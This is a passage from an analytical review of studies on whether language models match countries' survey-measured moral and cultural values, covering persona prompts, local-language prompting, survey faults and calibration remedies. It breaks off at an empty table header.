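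Zewail and colleagues found the same pattern with a second set of moral values, such as family duty, reciprocity and bravery, using data from 63 countries. They then surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in languages including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. When they prompted the models in the same languages, the models still underestimated moral values in non-Western populations.

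Mohammad Atari, one of Zewail's co-authors, says estimates may be more accurate for countries with more press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. One possible reason is that a free press gives models more text written by a country's own people to learn from. But countries with a free press also tend to be rich and Western, so their people's values may already be closer to the models' default answers. Atari also suspects that the training that makes chatbots polite and inoffensive contributes to the errors. That training relies heavily on human feedback, and if most of the reviewers are Western, it could tilt the answers towards Western values even when the original text included local views.

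### The same questionnaire with other models

*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025), a smaller study with the same questionnaire, did not find that models match African countries worse than European ones. Münker prompted six open-weight models to answer as people from 19 countries and collected 50 sets of answers for each combination. The average gap was 1.42 for the five African countries and 1.57 for the five European ones. Münker concludes that the models represent Western countries better, but the study's figures don't show this.

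Mistral 7B did so badly that it distorts the averages, so the table shows it separately and gives averages for the other five models.

| Country | Average gap, all six models | Average gap without Mistral 7B | Gap for Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1.24 | 0.84 | 3.24 |
| Nigeria | 1.32 | 0.84 | 3.74 |
| Egypt | 1.54 | 0.89 | 4.79 |
| Morocco | 1.46 | 0.91 | 4.20 |
| Belgium | 1.32 | 0.97 | 3.09 |
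| Saudi Arabia | 1.59 | 0.97 | 4.68 |
| Ireland | 1.96 | 1.68 | 3.32 |
| New Zealand | 1.77 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| Japan | 2.97 | 3.22 | 1.71 |

Egypt's gap for Mistral 7B is 4.79, but two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4 points. The figures therefore can't be simple average differences per question, and it is safer to use them for ranking than for measuring how many points the models were off.

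The ranking nearly reverses between the last two columns. Without Mistral 7B, the models matched South Africa, Nigeria, Egypt and Morocco best and Japan worst. Mistral 7B matched Japan best and Egypt worst. We would expect this if each model gave roughly the same answers for every country, with Mistral 7B at one end of the scale and the others nearer the opposite end. A country would then score well if its survey values happened to be close to a model's usual answers, regardless of what the model had learned about that country.

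Münker's statistical tests partly support this reading. He checked whether a model's answers differed more between nationalities than between repeated runs for the same nationality. Mistral 7B's answers failed this test on 34 of the 36 statements, while Qwen 2.5 7B's passed on all but two. Qwen also had the smallest average gap of the six models (0.82). But differences between a model's answers can be consistent and still small, so passing the test doesn't mean that Qwen reproduced the real size of the differences between nationalities.

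A shared profile would explain why the same countries can be among the worst matched in one study and the best matched in the other. The models Zewail and colleagues tested gave estimates that were too high for Canada and too low for Nigeria, so that profile would lie between the two. Four of Münker's six models had a smaller gap for Nigeria than for Ireland, so their usual answers were probably closer to Nigeria's. This explanation is a guess, because the studies used different prompts and models, and Münker reports only the size of the gaps.

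*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) found that models trained on English text estimated moral norms more accurately for rich Western countries than for others. It also found that average moral ratings in European and North American countries correlate at 0.938. A model that had learned only American norms would therefore do well on most of Europe too, so an outsider's view of any country isn't needed to explain the result. The study warns that errors about other countries, on subjects such as abortion, political violence and wife-beating, could lead models to write stereotypical text, but this warning isn't evidence that stereotypes caused the errors.

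### Do models exaggerate the differences between countries?

Models exaggerate some group differences, such as those between political parties. The data on 11 countries in *LLMs and Cultural Values* show whether they also exaggerate differences between nationalities. The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the country averages divided by their mean. A higher number means the countries differ more. The last column is for English prompts that told the model to answer from the perspective of, say, a Turkish person.

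| Subject of the question | Variation between countries in the survey | Variation in the models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of politics | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Importance of leisure time | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Importance of religion | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Suicide | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Sex before marriage | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Casual sex | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Homosexuality | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Abortion | 0.45 | 0.18 |
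| Average of all 39 WVS questions | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The models exaggerated some differences between countries and understated others. On the importance of politics, their answers varied more than twice as much between countries as the survey answers did, and they tended to rank the countries in the wrong order. On religion, they slightly exaggerated the differences but ranked the countries mostly in the right order. On sex and abortion, where people in different countries disagree most, the models' answers differed too little.

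Part of that shrinkage comes from the measure, the coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation by the mean. If country averages have a standard deviation of 2, the coefficient is 0.5 when the mean is 4 but 0.25 when the mean is 8. The models rated homosexuality as highly justifiable in most settings, which raises the mean and lowers the coefficient even if the spread stays the same. Those high ratings are also an error, but not one that relying on national stereotypes would produce. Attitudes to homosexuality are among the best-known differences between the Netherlands and Russia, so stereotyped answers would have exaggerated the gap between them.

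Results from prompts in different languages are similarly mixed. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's moral judgements with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. On personal and bioethical matters, the model's judgements clustered around values typical of rich Western countries, whatever the language of the prompt. It judged breaches of civic duty strictly, with little variation. Its answers varied more than the survey values only on political violence.

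The answers of the Saudi and American personas that Asseri and Asseri tested also differed less than the two countries' published scores. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that models exaggerate national differences on certain topics, but not the prediction that they do so generally. One of those topics is the importance of politics, which most people wouldn't first associate with national stereotypes.

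### A pull towards four countries

*LLMs and Cultural Values* found that the models leaned towards the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, even when a prompt named another country. The table shows how strongly, using correlations over 23 questions, averaged over all models and again for English persona prompts. The third column shows how well answers from an Arab perspective, which the study used for Egypt, matched the survey in each of these other countries.

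| Country | Match with its own persona | Match with the Arab persona | Match between its persona and Germans |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Turkey | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Brazil | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Iran | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| China | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Russia | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

An Indian persona matched Germans' survey answers much better than Indians'. Few outsiders imagine that Indians think like Germans, so this error is not a stereotype of Indians. For all six countries, the Arab persona matched the survey better than the country's own persona did.

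The Arab perspective probably improved the match for all six countries because it moved the answers furthest from the default. Answering as Arabs can hardly have given the models better information about Chinese opinion. All six countries lie some way from the default, apparently in broadly the same direction, so a large, generic shift towards traditional values brought the answers closer to each of them. Naming India or Turkey shifted the answers too little.

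This gives the outsider explanation some support. If Arabs have a stronger reputation for traditional values in English text than Indians or Turks do, a model relying on reputations would adjust its answers most for Arabs. The result for Egypt was only moderate, at 0.48, though it is not strictly comparable with the others because Egyptians were not asked four of the questions, three about sex and one about prostitution.

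Japan's place among the four countries is a reason not to attribute the whole pull to English text. Japanese people's answers correlate closely with those of Germans, Americans and Dutch people, so a model with a Western default will match Japan regardless of what its training data contains about the country. Llama 3.1's official training languages don't explain its results either. They include Hindi and Portuguese but not Dutch or Japanese, yet the model matched the Netherlands and Japan much better than India and Brazil.

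### Does the local language add a local view?

If models learned about a country mainly from English text, prompting them in the country's own language should add little. The studies seem to disagree on whether it helps. Liu and colleagues found that changing the language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 cases, while *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that combining the local language with a persona was no more effective than an English persona prompt.

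The 240 cases combine eight models, ten countries and three kinds of English prompt, one of which contained real survey results for the country as examples. Liu and colleagues had each model state the percentage of people who would choose each option, and scored the result from 0 to 1 by comparing whole response distributions. These are the averages over the eight models:

| Country and prompt | English | Local language | Gain |
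|---|---|---|---|
| China, no persona | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.024 |
| China, persona | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.024 |
| Germany, no persona | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.020 |
| Germany, persona | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.016 |

Changing the language helped about as much as naming the country in English, and using both helped more than either alone. But the gains are small. On a question with four options, a gain of 0.024 means the answers moved about 0.07 of a step closer to the survey. The count of 82% treats all gains alike, however small. For example, when GPT-5 answered as a German, switching from English to German raised its score from 0.9129 to 0.9130.

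*LLMs and Cultural Values* used correlation, and its answer depends on what is correlated. The first row below shows whether the models put the countries in the right order on a given question, and the second shows whether they put the questions in the right order for a given country.

| Comparison (WVS questions) | Local language, no country named | Local language, persona | English, persona |
|---|---|---|---|
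| Across countries, for each question | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Across questions, for each country | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Using the local language slightly improved the answers on the second measure, much as Liu and colleagues found, and worsened them mainly on the first. A change of language can bring a country's answers closer to the survey while obscuring how that country differs from others, as Arabic prompts did for the Arab countries. Correlation also ignores constant offsets, so a change of language that corrected such an offset would reduce the distance that Liu and colleagues measured but leave the correlation unchanged.

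The effect of using the local language also depends on the country. When the model was given a persona in both languages, switching from English to Chinese raised the match with China from 0.43 to 0.53, and switching to Hindi raised the match with India from 0.20 to 0.33. Arabic lowered the match with Egypt from 0.48 to 0.41, and Russian lowered the match with Russia from 0.46 to 0.39. In a study with more countries like China than like Russia, the local language would appear to help.

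The older result from Durmus and colleagues is easier to reconcile. They tested three translations on one model and calculated its opinions from the probabilities it gave to each answer. Liu and colleagues argue that these probabilities are poorly calibrated, meaning they don't reliably reflect the model's estimate of the share of people who would choose each option.

Text in other languages evidently adds something, at least for China and Germany, so a purely English picture can't be the whole explanation. But it adds too little to be strong evidence against that explanation. Models may also contain local information that they don't use unless the prompt asks for it. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues, 2025) found that models often gave English-centred responses even when writing in other languages, but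 that naming the culture made the responses significantly more local.

### Where stereotypes do appear

The clearest stereotypes appear in text that models write freely, not in their answers on a scale. *LLMs and Cultural Values* asked models for only a number, but some added text. Asked about an ideal job from a Dutch perspective, Gemini described organising bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama began several of its answers as a Russian with "Comrade". These examples don't mean that the accompanying numbers were wrong, and the Dutch persona matched Dutch survey values better than any other persona matched those of its own country.

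*Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) found more serious stereotyping in debates that models generated in several languages. It measured how often the models gave each group a stereotyped role, with an even split being 20% per group. In debates about terrorism, the models gave the stereotyped role to Arabs more than 80% of the time in 27 of 28 model-language combinations. The exception was GPT-4o in Arabic, at 78.5%. In English debates about backwardness, GPT-4o gave the role to Africans 58.4% of the time, and DeepSeek did so 40.4% of the time. Western groups almost never received it.

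These results fit the outsider explanation well, because they match a reputation and, for Arabs, hardly change with the language. But linking a group with terrorism is different from predicting its members' opinions. A model can cast Arabs as terrorists in a debate and still answer correctly that Egyptians almost never consider terrorism justifiable. Personas also don't always match a reputation. Llama's answer as a Jordanian, for example, expressed comfort with having heavy drinkers as neighbours.

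### People inside a country also write in English

Indians, Kenyans and Nigerians publish a great deal in English about their own countries, so English text about a country is not always written by outsiders. If outsiders' descriptions were the only problem, models should match survey values better for these countries than for countries where few people write in English.

Kazemi and colleagues thought that English text had helped GPT-4o with India, but in *LLMs and Cultural Values* the English-language Indian persona had the weakest match of all 11 personas. One possible reason is that Indians who write in English are more educated, urban and wealthy than most Indians, and their opinions may be closer to the Western default. A weak match may therefore not mean that a model has an outsider's picture of India, since it could have learned from Indians whose opinions differ from the average.

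Existing studies can't separate misrepresentation from limited data as causes of these errors. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, which covers 125 countries, notes that either or both could explain the larger errors for poorer, non-Western countries, and that earlier work has not clearly distinguished between them. A more direct test would train otherwise identical models on equal amounts of English text about India, one on text by foreigners, one on text by English-speaking Indians, and one on text translated from Hindi and other Indian languages. If the outsider explanation is right, the model trained on foreigners' text should do worst, and its errors should reflect India's reputation abroad.

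## Could the survey or the scoring be at fault instead of the model?

The surveys, which the explanations so far have treated as correct, have faults of their own. They leave out countries and questions, some translations change the meaning, people may hide their views from interviewers, and the answers are several years old. These faults could account for some of the mismatches on political questions in unfree countries, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain the biggest mismatches, such as GPT-4o's for Jordan and Finland.

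### How wrong would the survey have to be?

Suppose that a country's true position on the cultural map is a distance $t$ from where the survey places it. Correcting the survey would change the default gap by at most $t$, and the remaining gap also by at most $t$, so the improvement can change by at most $2t$. A survey error can therefore turn an improvement into a worsening, or the reverse, only if

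$$t \geq \frac{|\text{improvement}|}{2}$$

The table applies this to the GPT-4o results of Tao and colleagues.

| Country or territory | Default gap | Remaining gap | Smallest survey error that could reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 | 1.9 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 | 1.1 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 | 1.1 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 | 1.0 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 | 1.0 |
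| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 | 0.8 |

A survey error of 1.1 would move Finland more than halfway to Uruguay on the map, and to explain these results it would also have to be in exactly the right direction. Almost no fault in the survey could therefore account for Jordan's improvement or the European countries' worsening. A survey fault is slightly more plausible as an explanation for Taiwan's worsening.

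Survey error can erase small effects much more easily. The same rule applies to the distances between response distributions that Wedgwood and colleagues used. GPT-5.4's average improvement of 0.114 for the three Arab samples would remain with any survey error below 0.057, which is about half a point on a 1 to 10 scale. Its improvement of 0.010 for Britain could disappear with an error of a twentieth of a point.

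### Missing countries and missing questions

The seventh wave of the WVS covers 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. Only eight of Africa's 54 countries are among them. EUDAT's *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set WVS7v3.0.0* lists Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia in addition to the four in sub-Saharan Africa. Central Asia has better coverage, with four of its five countries included (all but Turkmenistan).

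For the five countries missing from the cultural map, the question without valid answers differs:

- **Egypt:** homosexuality. IHSN lists the variables in the 2018 Egyptian data, and the other nine questions are all there.
- **Uzbekistan:** signing petitions. None of the 1,500 respondents in 2011 has a valid answer, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey 2011, Wave 6* (2021).
- **Tajikistan and Kuwait:** probably homosexuality. Equaldex's *Justifiability of homosexuality*, a compilation of WVS answers, doesn't name Tajikistan among the countries with answers from 2017 to 2022, and Equaldex doesn't name Kuwait for 2010 to 2014. Abortion isn't the problem in Tajikistan, since all 1,200 respondents answered that question.
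- **Qatar:** some other question, because Qataris did answer the one on homosexuality.

The petition question also has no valid answers from Belarus in 2011, according to IHSN. Belarus stayed on the map, so another survey there must have filled the gap. A country that the WVS rarely surveys has no other survey to fill such a gap.

Leaving out five countries hardly affects the overall result. Naming the country helped GPT-4o for 71.0% of the countries included. Adding the other five would change that share to between 67.9% (if all five got worse) and 72.3% (if all five improved). If GPT-4o's default answers were as far from each of the five as from Jordan, the average default gap would rise only from 2.42 to about 2.50.

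Missing questions matter more for individual countries. The Egyptian data cover confidence in parliament and the political parties, but not in the government, the courts, the police or the armed forces. Newer models do worst on trust in institutions, so a good score for Egypt may partly reflect the fact that hard questions are missing. Kazemi and colleagues dropped 17 questions from their whole study because each was missing in at least one country, with gaps in Iran, Zimbabwe, Tajikistan and Nigeria. That kept the comparison fair, but it may have removed some of the questions on which those countries differ most from the rest. In both cases, the missing questions are more likely to hide a model's failures than to make it look worse than it is.

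### Questionnaires that differ in meaning

Native speakers compared the questionnaires for Kazemi and colleagues and found several differences. One statement in the English version is that children suffer when a mother works for pay. In the Vietnamese version, they suffer when she spends too much time working, which is easier to agree with. The Hausa version uses *ta'addanci*, which means "terrorism", where the English version uses "crime". The Swahili *imani* doesn't fully convey "religion", and parts of the Shona version use unfamiliar wording.

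How much this matters depends on the language of the prompt. GPT-4o saw the same Hausa text as the people interviewed, so if it read Hausa well, it too was answering about terrorism. On a question like this, studies that prompt only in English, such as those by Tao and colleagues and by Jian and colleagues, would compare a model's answer about crime with Nigerians' answers about terrorism.

Translation faults also occur in languages with plenty of text online. The Russian term for "housewife" means something like an owner who is at home, and the Mandarin question on whether it can be justified for a man to beat his wife leaves out "for a man".

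There are also probably too few badly translated questions to explain the gap between countries. With 94 questions, each one adds about one percentage point to a country's error rate if the model gets it wrong. The best and worst countries in that study are at least 24 points apart, so translation alone could explain the difference only if about 23 questions in one questionnaire were misleading enough to turn a correct answer into an error. The checkers singled out only one word each in Hausa and Swahili, though the comment on Shona doesn't give a number. Faulty wording can explain a surprising result on one question, such as Vietnamese views on working mothers, but it is unlikely to explain the whole regional pattern.

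### Do the same answers mean the same thing everywhere?

Even when a survey question is translated well, answers from different countries may not be comparable. People who sign a petition in Finland may be showing that they value self-expression, while those who sign one in Belarus may be showing that they are willing to face danger. The cultural map gives the question the same weight in both countries.

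The political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested this assumption in 2016. If the map's axes measure the same values everywhere, the answers that make up an axis should correlate in much the same way within every country. They found that this held only for a small group of rich democracies, and concluded that the scores can't be compared worldwide. Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who developed the map, replied that a country's average can be meaningful even if the answers correlate differently among its individual citizens. They pointed out that the averages are related to other features of a country, such as its level of democracy, as their theory predicts. Survey researchers still disagree about this. *Multilingual != Multicultural* mentions the problem but still uses the survey as its ground truth, as nearly all studies of models do.

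The dispute affects some conclusions about models more than others. Since the model's answers get the same weights as people's, the horizontal distance on the map is, apart from missing answers and the averaging over years,

$$x_m - x_s = 1.81 \sum_{q=1}^{10} w_q \, \frac{a_q - s_q}{\sigma_q}$$

where $a_q$ is the model's answer to question $q$, $s_q$ the country's survey mean, $\sigma_q$ the spread of answers in the whole dataset, and $w_q$ the question's weight. If the model gives the same answers as the country, the distance is zero whatever the axis means there. A match therefore doesn't depend on who is right about comparability. Saying that a gap of 2 in Ghana is as serious as a gap of 2 in Germany does depend on it, and so does any ranking of countries by their gaps.

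The mismatch may also come from how people use answer scales. In some countries people choose the ends of a scale more readily, or agree more often with whatever the interviewer reads out. Suppose people in two countries hold the same view, but report it as 7 in one and 9 in the other. A model that answers 7 for both has the opinion right but misses the second survey by 2 points. Neighbouring countries may share such habits, which could produce a regional pattern. For anyone who wants the model to predict survey answers, missing these habits would still be a real failure.

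### Fear of the interviewer and censored text

Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan stood out for errors in the study by Kazemi and colleagues, and three of the four score below 50 out of 100 for internet freedom. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that private interviews capture what people there believe better than censored text does, and that models trained on such text may never match those beliefs. But people who are careful online may also be careful with a stranger asking survey questions at their door, so the survey may be wrong too.

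The two errors can add up or cancel out. In this invented example, people's real trust in their government is 4 on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Situation | Survey mean | Model's answer | Measured error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People exaggerate to interviewers, the model has it right | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| People exaggerate, and so does the censored text the model learned from | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
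| People are honest, but the text is censored | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| People exaggerate, and the model learned from critical exiles | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

GPT-5.4's underestimate of Chinese trust in institutions could belong in the first or the last row, since some respondents may have overstated their trust. Overstated trust can't explain the model's overestimate for India, because it would make the real error larger than the measured one.

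Refusals are only a rough sign that respondents are being cautious. In Kazakhstan, 125 of 1,276 respondents have no valid answer on homosexuality, according to IHSN. Even if all of them would have chosen 10, the mean would rise by less than 0.9 points. In Tajikistan, none of the 1,200 respondents refused the abortion question or said "don't know", according to IHSN, and 73% chose 1 or 2. Tajiks may be comfortable with the subject, or they may have felt obliged to give an acceptable answer.

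Survey researchers have ways to protect people who hold risky opinions. In a list experiment, for example, respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, and half of them get a list with the sensitive statement added. The difference between the two groups' average counts is the share who agree with that statement. None of the model studies described here compares its results with such data.

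Of all the faults in the survey, respondents' fear of answering honestly could most easily create a regional pattern, because it varies with political freedom and should be strongest on politics, one of GPT-4o's weak topics for languages with little web text. But fear can't explain why the match with the survey got worse for Finland, Switzerland and Taiwan, where people can criticise the government safely. It also explains the Egyptian answers on working mothers poorly, because many of the 77% who agreed that young children suffer would have had to hide a different opinion on a question that carries little danger.

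### Old answers

The Tajik fieldwork took place in January and February 2020, according to GHDx's *Tajikistan World Values Survey 2020*, and the Egyptian and Kazakh interviews date from 2018. The next wave was due between 2024 and 2026 but is now scheduled to finish at the end of 2028. Until then, researchers will be comparing new models with answers up to a decade old.

Tao and colleagues averaged surveys going back further, to 2005. Ghana, which had the third-largest default gap with GPT-4o (3.95), wasn't in the seventh wave, so its survey values were about ten years old or more when they tested the model.

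Equaldex's two compilations list the shares of people who rated homosexuality 1 to 3 (not justifiable) or 8 to 10 (justifiable). They show how much these shares can change between survey waves.

| Country | Not justifiable, 2010–2014 | Not justifiable, 2017–2022 | Justifiable, 2010–2014 | Justifiable, 2017–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 27% | 13% | 37% | 64% |
| Japan | 28% | 15% | 23% | 43% |
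| Morocco | 89% | 68% | 1% | 6% |
| Iraq | 84% | 56% | 1% | 2% |
| Libya | 79% | 92% | 5% | 1% |
| Nigeria | 88% | 94% | 2% | 2% |
| Jordan | 94% | 95% | 0% | 1% |

Germany and Japan became much more accepting, so an average over several waves makes them look more conservative than they are now. A persona that described today's Germans correctly would not match that average. In Iraq, the share who chose 1 to 3 fell by 28 percentage points, but hardly anyone moved to the accepting end. Opinion may have shifted that fast, or the two surveys may have reached different people or worded the question differently. If the surveys differed in either way, the Iraqi figures are an uncertain target for any model.

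Old survey data mostly add noise, because countries in every region changed, and in both directions. Old data could matter more for trust in governments, which can change within months. They don't explain why naming Jordan in the prompt helps so much, because Jordanians gave almost the same answers on homosexuality in both periods.

Surveys can also cover a narrower group than the prompt suggests. The 2010 survey in Qatar interviewed only Qatari citizens, according to SESRI's *Qatar World Values Survey* (2014), although most of Qatar's residents are foreigners. A persona "from Qatar" could reasonably be a citizen or a foreign resident.

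### Free answers and reversed scales

People can answer a survey only by choosing an option, but a model can also write a paragraph. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, tested whether the format changes how well models match a country. Five models answered the ten map questions as a married, highly educated man of 52 from Dhaka, Berlin or New York. They did so in four formats:

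- the original answer scale
- the same scale with its order reversed, so that 10 meant "never justifiable" instead of "always justifiable"
- a written opinion on a statement such as "Abortion is always justifiable", with an instruction to take a clear stance
- a written opinion on the same statement, with an invitation to express itself freely

GPT-4o then converted the written opinions into points on the survey scale. Its conversions agreed with human checkers 95.7% of the time. The table gives the scores for English prompts. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and near misses earn partial credit. The averages are over the five models.

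| | Original scale | Reversed scale | Written, clear stance | Written, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, GPT-4o | 85.0 | 61.9 | 81.9 | 61.6 |
| Bangladesh, GPT-4 | 66.1 | 67.4 | 66.6 | 61.9 |
| Bangladesh, Llama 3.3 70B | 77.8 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 78.6 |
| Bangladesh, Mistral Large 2 | 56.7 | 75.6 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Bangladesh, DeepSeek-R1 | 78.2 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| **Bangladesh, average** | 72.8 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 71.6 |
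| **Germany, average** | 69.2 | 70.9 | 60.4 | 72.4 |
| **United States, average** | 58.6 | 55.1 | 68.8 | 66.8 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match cultures better when they can answer freely, with Bangladesh as an exception. The average scores support this clearly only for the United States, where written answers scored 8 to 10 points higher than the original scale. For Germany, one written format did better and the other did worse. Kabir and colleagues also count how often each format scored best, but two of the four formats are written, so a written format would score best half the time by chance.

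The published scores for Bengali prompts can't show whether the survey or the scoring is at fault, because three of the four columns for Bangladesh repeat the English figures, moved one column to the right. This looks like a copying error. Kabir and colleagues also used the Hofstede questionnaire, and there the Bengali results matched Bangladesh's published scores less well when the models wrote freely. The average correlation was 0.38 on the original scale but −0.22 with free writing, where the models often gave little reasoning. Each correlation compares only six numbers, so it is very imprecise.

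Reversing the scale changed a model's score by 8 points on average, and GPT-4o's score for Bangladesh by 23. Some models gained and others lost, so the average across models moved by only 0.1 points for Bangladesh, 1.7 for Germany and 3.4 for the United States. The order of the options is a large source of noise in any study that uses one model and one wording, but it doesn't favour a region here.

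Bangladesh scored higher than the United States in all four formats and higher than Germany in three. This fits the finding that newer models can do well on countries very different from the English-speaking world. It also makes the closed answer scale an unlikely cause of poor results in poorer countries. However, the test covered only ten questions and one type of man, and few Bangladeshis have his level of education.

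The models gave no usable opinion in about 5% to 7% of their written answers for Germany and the United States, mostly on God and abortion, but always gave one for Bangladesh and for the Philippines, which Kabir and colleagues added as a check. Kabir and colleagues interpret the evasions as a sign of German and American individualism, since the models called these matters private. It is at least as likely that the models kept their usual caution when the persona was close to their default.

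Some mismatch would remain even with a perfect format. When *Multilingual != Multicultural* drew repeated samples of people from the same country's survey, the samples' opinions correlated with each other at only 0.66 to 0.84. A model that reproduced a country's opinions exactly could hardly score higher than that on the same measure. Kazemi and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much people in a country disagree and the error rate for that country, so disagreement among respondents doesn't explain why some countries have higher error rates than others.

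## What narrows the gap where a national persona prompt does not?

Training models on real survey answers narrows the gap most. It brings them much closer to the survey values of most countries, including African countries left out of the training. But nearly all of these methods need national survey data, which many countries lack.

The remedies also test the explanations for the gap. If a model lacks information about a country, giving it survey results should help. If it has the information but doesn't use it, a different instruction should help, and if it relies on a stereotype, giving it details about individuals should help. Changing the instruction helps somewhat, since third-person prompts mostly work better than persona prompts and seem to get some answers that models otherwise refuse to give. Prompting in the local language and using locally built models have helped little.

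### Survey answers in the prompt

An early method that takes little compute puts a country's answers to other survey questions into the prompt. Choenni and Shutova (2025), in *Self-Alignment*, rewrote 237 WVS questions as sentences with a blank, such as "Religion is _ to me", and two options for filling it. Before each sentence they placed five similar ones, each completed with the target country's majority answer.

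The examples helped about as much for Iran and Turkey as for the United States. With the model Command R, they improved 65% of the imperfect answers for the United States, 65% for Iran and 62% for Turkey, and worsened fewer than 10% for each country. With another model, BLOOMZ, they improved 49% of the imperfect answers for Pakistan and worsened 36%. These results compare the same prompt with and without examples, so they don't show whether the examples work better than a persona prompt. Choenni and Shutova also asked each question only ten times and counted only answers that started out imperfect, so some would have improved by chance.

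They tested no African or Central Asian country. Their criteria included a minimum of 10,000 Wikipedia articles per language, which excludes some of the languages that most need help.

### Personas built from real people's answers

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, give the model the values of individual respondents. For Moldova, the method works like this:

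1. Draw a sample of Moldovans who took the survey.
2. Take each person's answers to the ten questions behind the cultural map.
3. Replace each answer with a sentence starting with "You" that describes someone who would give it. Another language model writes these sentences in advance.
4. Give the model all ten sentences and a new survey question, and read off the probability it assigns to each answer option.
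5. Average these probabilities over all the sampled people.

The sentences in a persona need careful wording. For example, a sentence about opposing homosexuality should not imply that the person is conservative about everything. Personas worded less carefully matched the survey less well.

Abels and colleagues tested 12 models on 35 other WVS questions for ten countries and territories, including Ghana and Jordan but none in Central Asia. Value personas had smaller errors than plain country prompts for most combinations of model and country. The gains were largest for countries poorly represented in training data, such as Ghana, while the plain prompts already did fairly well for Britain.

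The test somewhat favours the method, because the personas and the correct answers come from the same people. Someone who considers God very important will usually say the same about religion, and the importance of religion was one of the 35 questions. Answers to most of the other questions improved too, so such overlaps can't explain the whole gain. Ghana's data are also old, so a better match with them may not mean a better match with Ghanaians today.

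Demographic details about individuals helped much less than details about their values. Abels and colleagues found that personas based on traits such as age, gender and education produced larger errors than personas based on values. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave two small models up to eight such traits for each of more than 2,300 Americans. The share of answers that matched the person's own went from 37.0% to 36.6% for one model and from 39.1% to 39.8% for the other, and neither change was statistically significant.

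Adding a person's nationality also made little difference once the prompt described their values. The models can evidently infer which opinions tend to go with which values, even for people in very different countries. They lack, or fail to use, a good estimate of how common those values are in a given country. A stereotype is one kind of bad estimate, so the result doesn't rule out stereotyping as an explanation.

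Abels and colleagues found that rewording the instruction had only a modest effect on the error by comparison. They tried 14 versions, including one that asked for a prediction, one that warned against stereotypes and one that told the model not to be neutral.

### Spreading out answers that are too alike

Abels and colleagues also found that plain role-play gives answers far more concentrated than people's. They sampled 2,000 answers per prompt from Gemma 4 31B for each of four countries, and many landed on exactly the same point of the cultural map. Value personas spread the answers out more, but the answers still varied much less than those in the survey.

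The usual way to spread answers is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely options more likely. This also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues add a correction that restores the average:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T} \, e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's original probability for option $k$, $r_k$ is the option's number on the scale, $T$ is the temperature, and $\beta$ is set to keep the mean the same. This invented example uses $T = 2$. The last column gives the variance as a share of the maximum possible variance on a four-point scale.

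| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 81% | 14% | 1% | 2.12 | 0.09 |
| Higher temperature | 13% | 57% | 24% | 6% | 2.24 | 0.25 |
| With the correction | 16% | 59% | 20% | 4% | 2.12 | 0.23 |

This temperature correction brought the spread of the models' answers much closer to that of people's answers. It also requires survey data, because Abels and colleagues set the temperature for each question based on how much people disagreed on the other questions.

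### Fine-tuning, and the African countries left out

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, can teach it to reproduce whole response distributions. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used a third-person prompt, such as "How would someone from Andorra answer the following question", and compared the model's probabilities for the answer options with the survey shares. Training reduced this quantity:

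$$\text{loss} = \sum_i P_{\text{survey}}(o_i) \log \frac{P_{\text{survey}}(o_i)}{P_{\text{model}}(o_i)}$$

The loss is zero for a perfect match and very high when a model is confidently wrong. Andorrans' answers about how interested they are in politics split 15%, 29%, 28% and 28% across the four options. A model that put 97% on the second option and 1% on each of the others would have a loss of 1.92. A model that put 25% on every option would have a loss of 0.03, despite using no information about Andorra.

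Cao and colleagues trained seven models on 46 countries and 150 questions, leaving out all eight African countries in the seventh wave. The table shows how well four of the models matched those eight countries on the same questions, where 1 is a perfect match. As a check, the researchers also replaced the country in each prompt with a random one.

| Model | Before, random country | Before, correct country | After, random country | After, correct country |
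|---|---|---|---|---|
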